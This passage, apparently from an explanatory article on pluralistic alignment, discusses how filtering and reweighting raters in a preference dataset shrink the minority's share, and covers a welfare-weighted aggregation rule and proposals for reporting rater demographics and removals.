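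Reweighting to a stated population has the same weakness. In the case where group X loses more raters, X falls from 30% to 25.3% of those who remain. The developer can give each remaining member of X more weight to restore the 30%, but the filter has also changed opinion within the group. Only 34.5% of the remaining members of X hold the minority view, instead of half. After reweighting, the minority's share is

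$$0.3 \times 0.345 + 0.7 \times 0.039 = 13.1\%$$

This is slightly better than 11.6% but still far from 20%. Reweighting works well when people leave for reasons unrelated to their views, such as trouble with the software, which often affected Community Alignment's raters over 55.

Matching a population on some characteristics can also leave others unbalanced. The American part of Community Alignment has a subset of 350 raters chosen to match the population on age, gender and ethnicity. In the full American sample, 33% of raters described themselves as left-leaning and 17% as right-leaning. The political imbalance is slightly larger in the balanced subset, at 34% and 14%. Adding politics and education to the targets would help, but each extra characteristic leaves fewer people in each category. The subset has only about 34 Black raters, so an estimate of how they divide on a question could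 easily be wrong by nine percentage points.

Another option is to keep every attentive rater's judgment and merge them later by a published rule. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules for combining the values that different people place on a response. If $v$ is the response's value to one person, the combined score is

$$\text{score} = \left(\text{average of } v^{p}\right)^{1/p}, \quad \text{where } p = 1 - \alpha$$

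At α = 0 this is the ordinary average, and a larger α gives more weight to the people who benefit least. Suppose 80% of people value response A at 10 and the other 20% value it at 2, while everybody values response B at 6. A has the higher average, 8.4 to 6, but with α = 2 it scores only 5.6, so B wins. If a filter has reduced the minority's share to 11.6%, A scores 6.8 with α = 2 and wins under both rules. A developer who chose α = 2 to protect the minority would then still get the majority's choice. The method also needs ratings that mean the same thing for different people, and Bradley-Terry comparisons don't provide them.

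Wu and Bodhwani propose that researchers studying pluralistic alignment report, at minimum, whose preferences they measured, how they collected the judgments and responses, and how many people were in each subgroup. If researchers also released the removed raters' labels and the reason for each removal, others could apply a different filter and see how much the shares change. Some removed raters may not want their answers published, and detailed profiles could identify people in small groups. A developer could instead give outside researchers controlled access, or run several filters itself and publish only the resulting shares.
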